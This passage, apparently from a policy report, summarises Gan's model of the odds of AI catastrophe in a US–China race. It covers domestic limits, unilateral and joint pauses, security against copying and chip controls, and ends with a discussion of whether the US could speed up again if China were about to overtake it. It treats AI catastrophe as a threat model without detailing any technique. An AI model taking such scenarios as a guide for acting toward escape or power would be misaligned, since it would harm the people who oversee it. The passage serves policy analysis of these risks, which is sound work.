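The effect of a domestic limit also depends on its form. Gan estimates an 80% probability of catastrophe if both countries race, and tests what happens if only the leader adopts limits like those proposed for US law. Requiring the leader to devote at least 25% of its computing power to safety, with 5% left for capability research, lowers the probability to 41%. But a cap on monthly risk raises it to 97%, and a rule that researchers may use only older models raises it to 87%. These last two limits slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have very dangerous models of its own.

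A well-timed pause by the leader alone does better. If the leader stops for one year at the start and continues safety research, the probability falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both countries stop for a year. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and a two-year joint pause lowers the probability to 7%. But these figures hold only if the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the probability is 94% when the leader pauses alone and 79% when both countries pause for two years.

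Better security would give the leader more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies adds 2.9 months to the time it needs to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds only 1.3 months. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so racing ahead could give China the most dangerous models soon after American companies build them. A slowdown that companies used to improve security could lengthen the American lead.

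The group's last answer to the objection is that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That would require knowing how advanced China's AI was, which is as hard to find out without an agreement as with one. The restart could also be dangerous, because chips accumulated during the slowdown would all be available for capability research at once.
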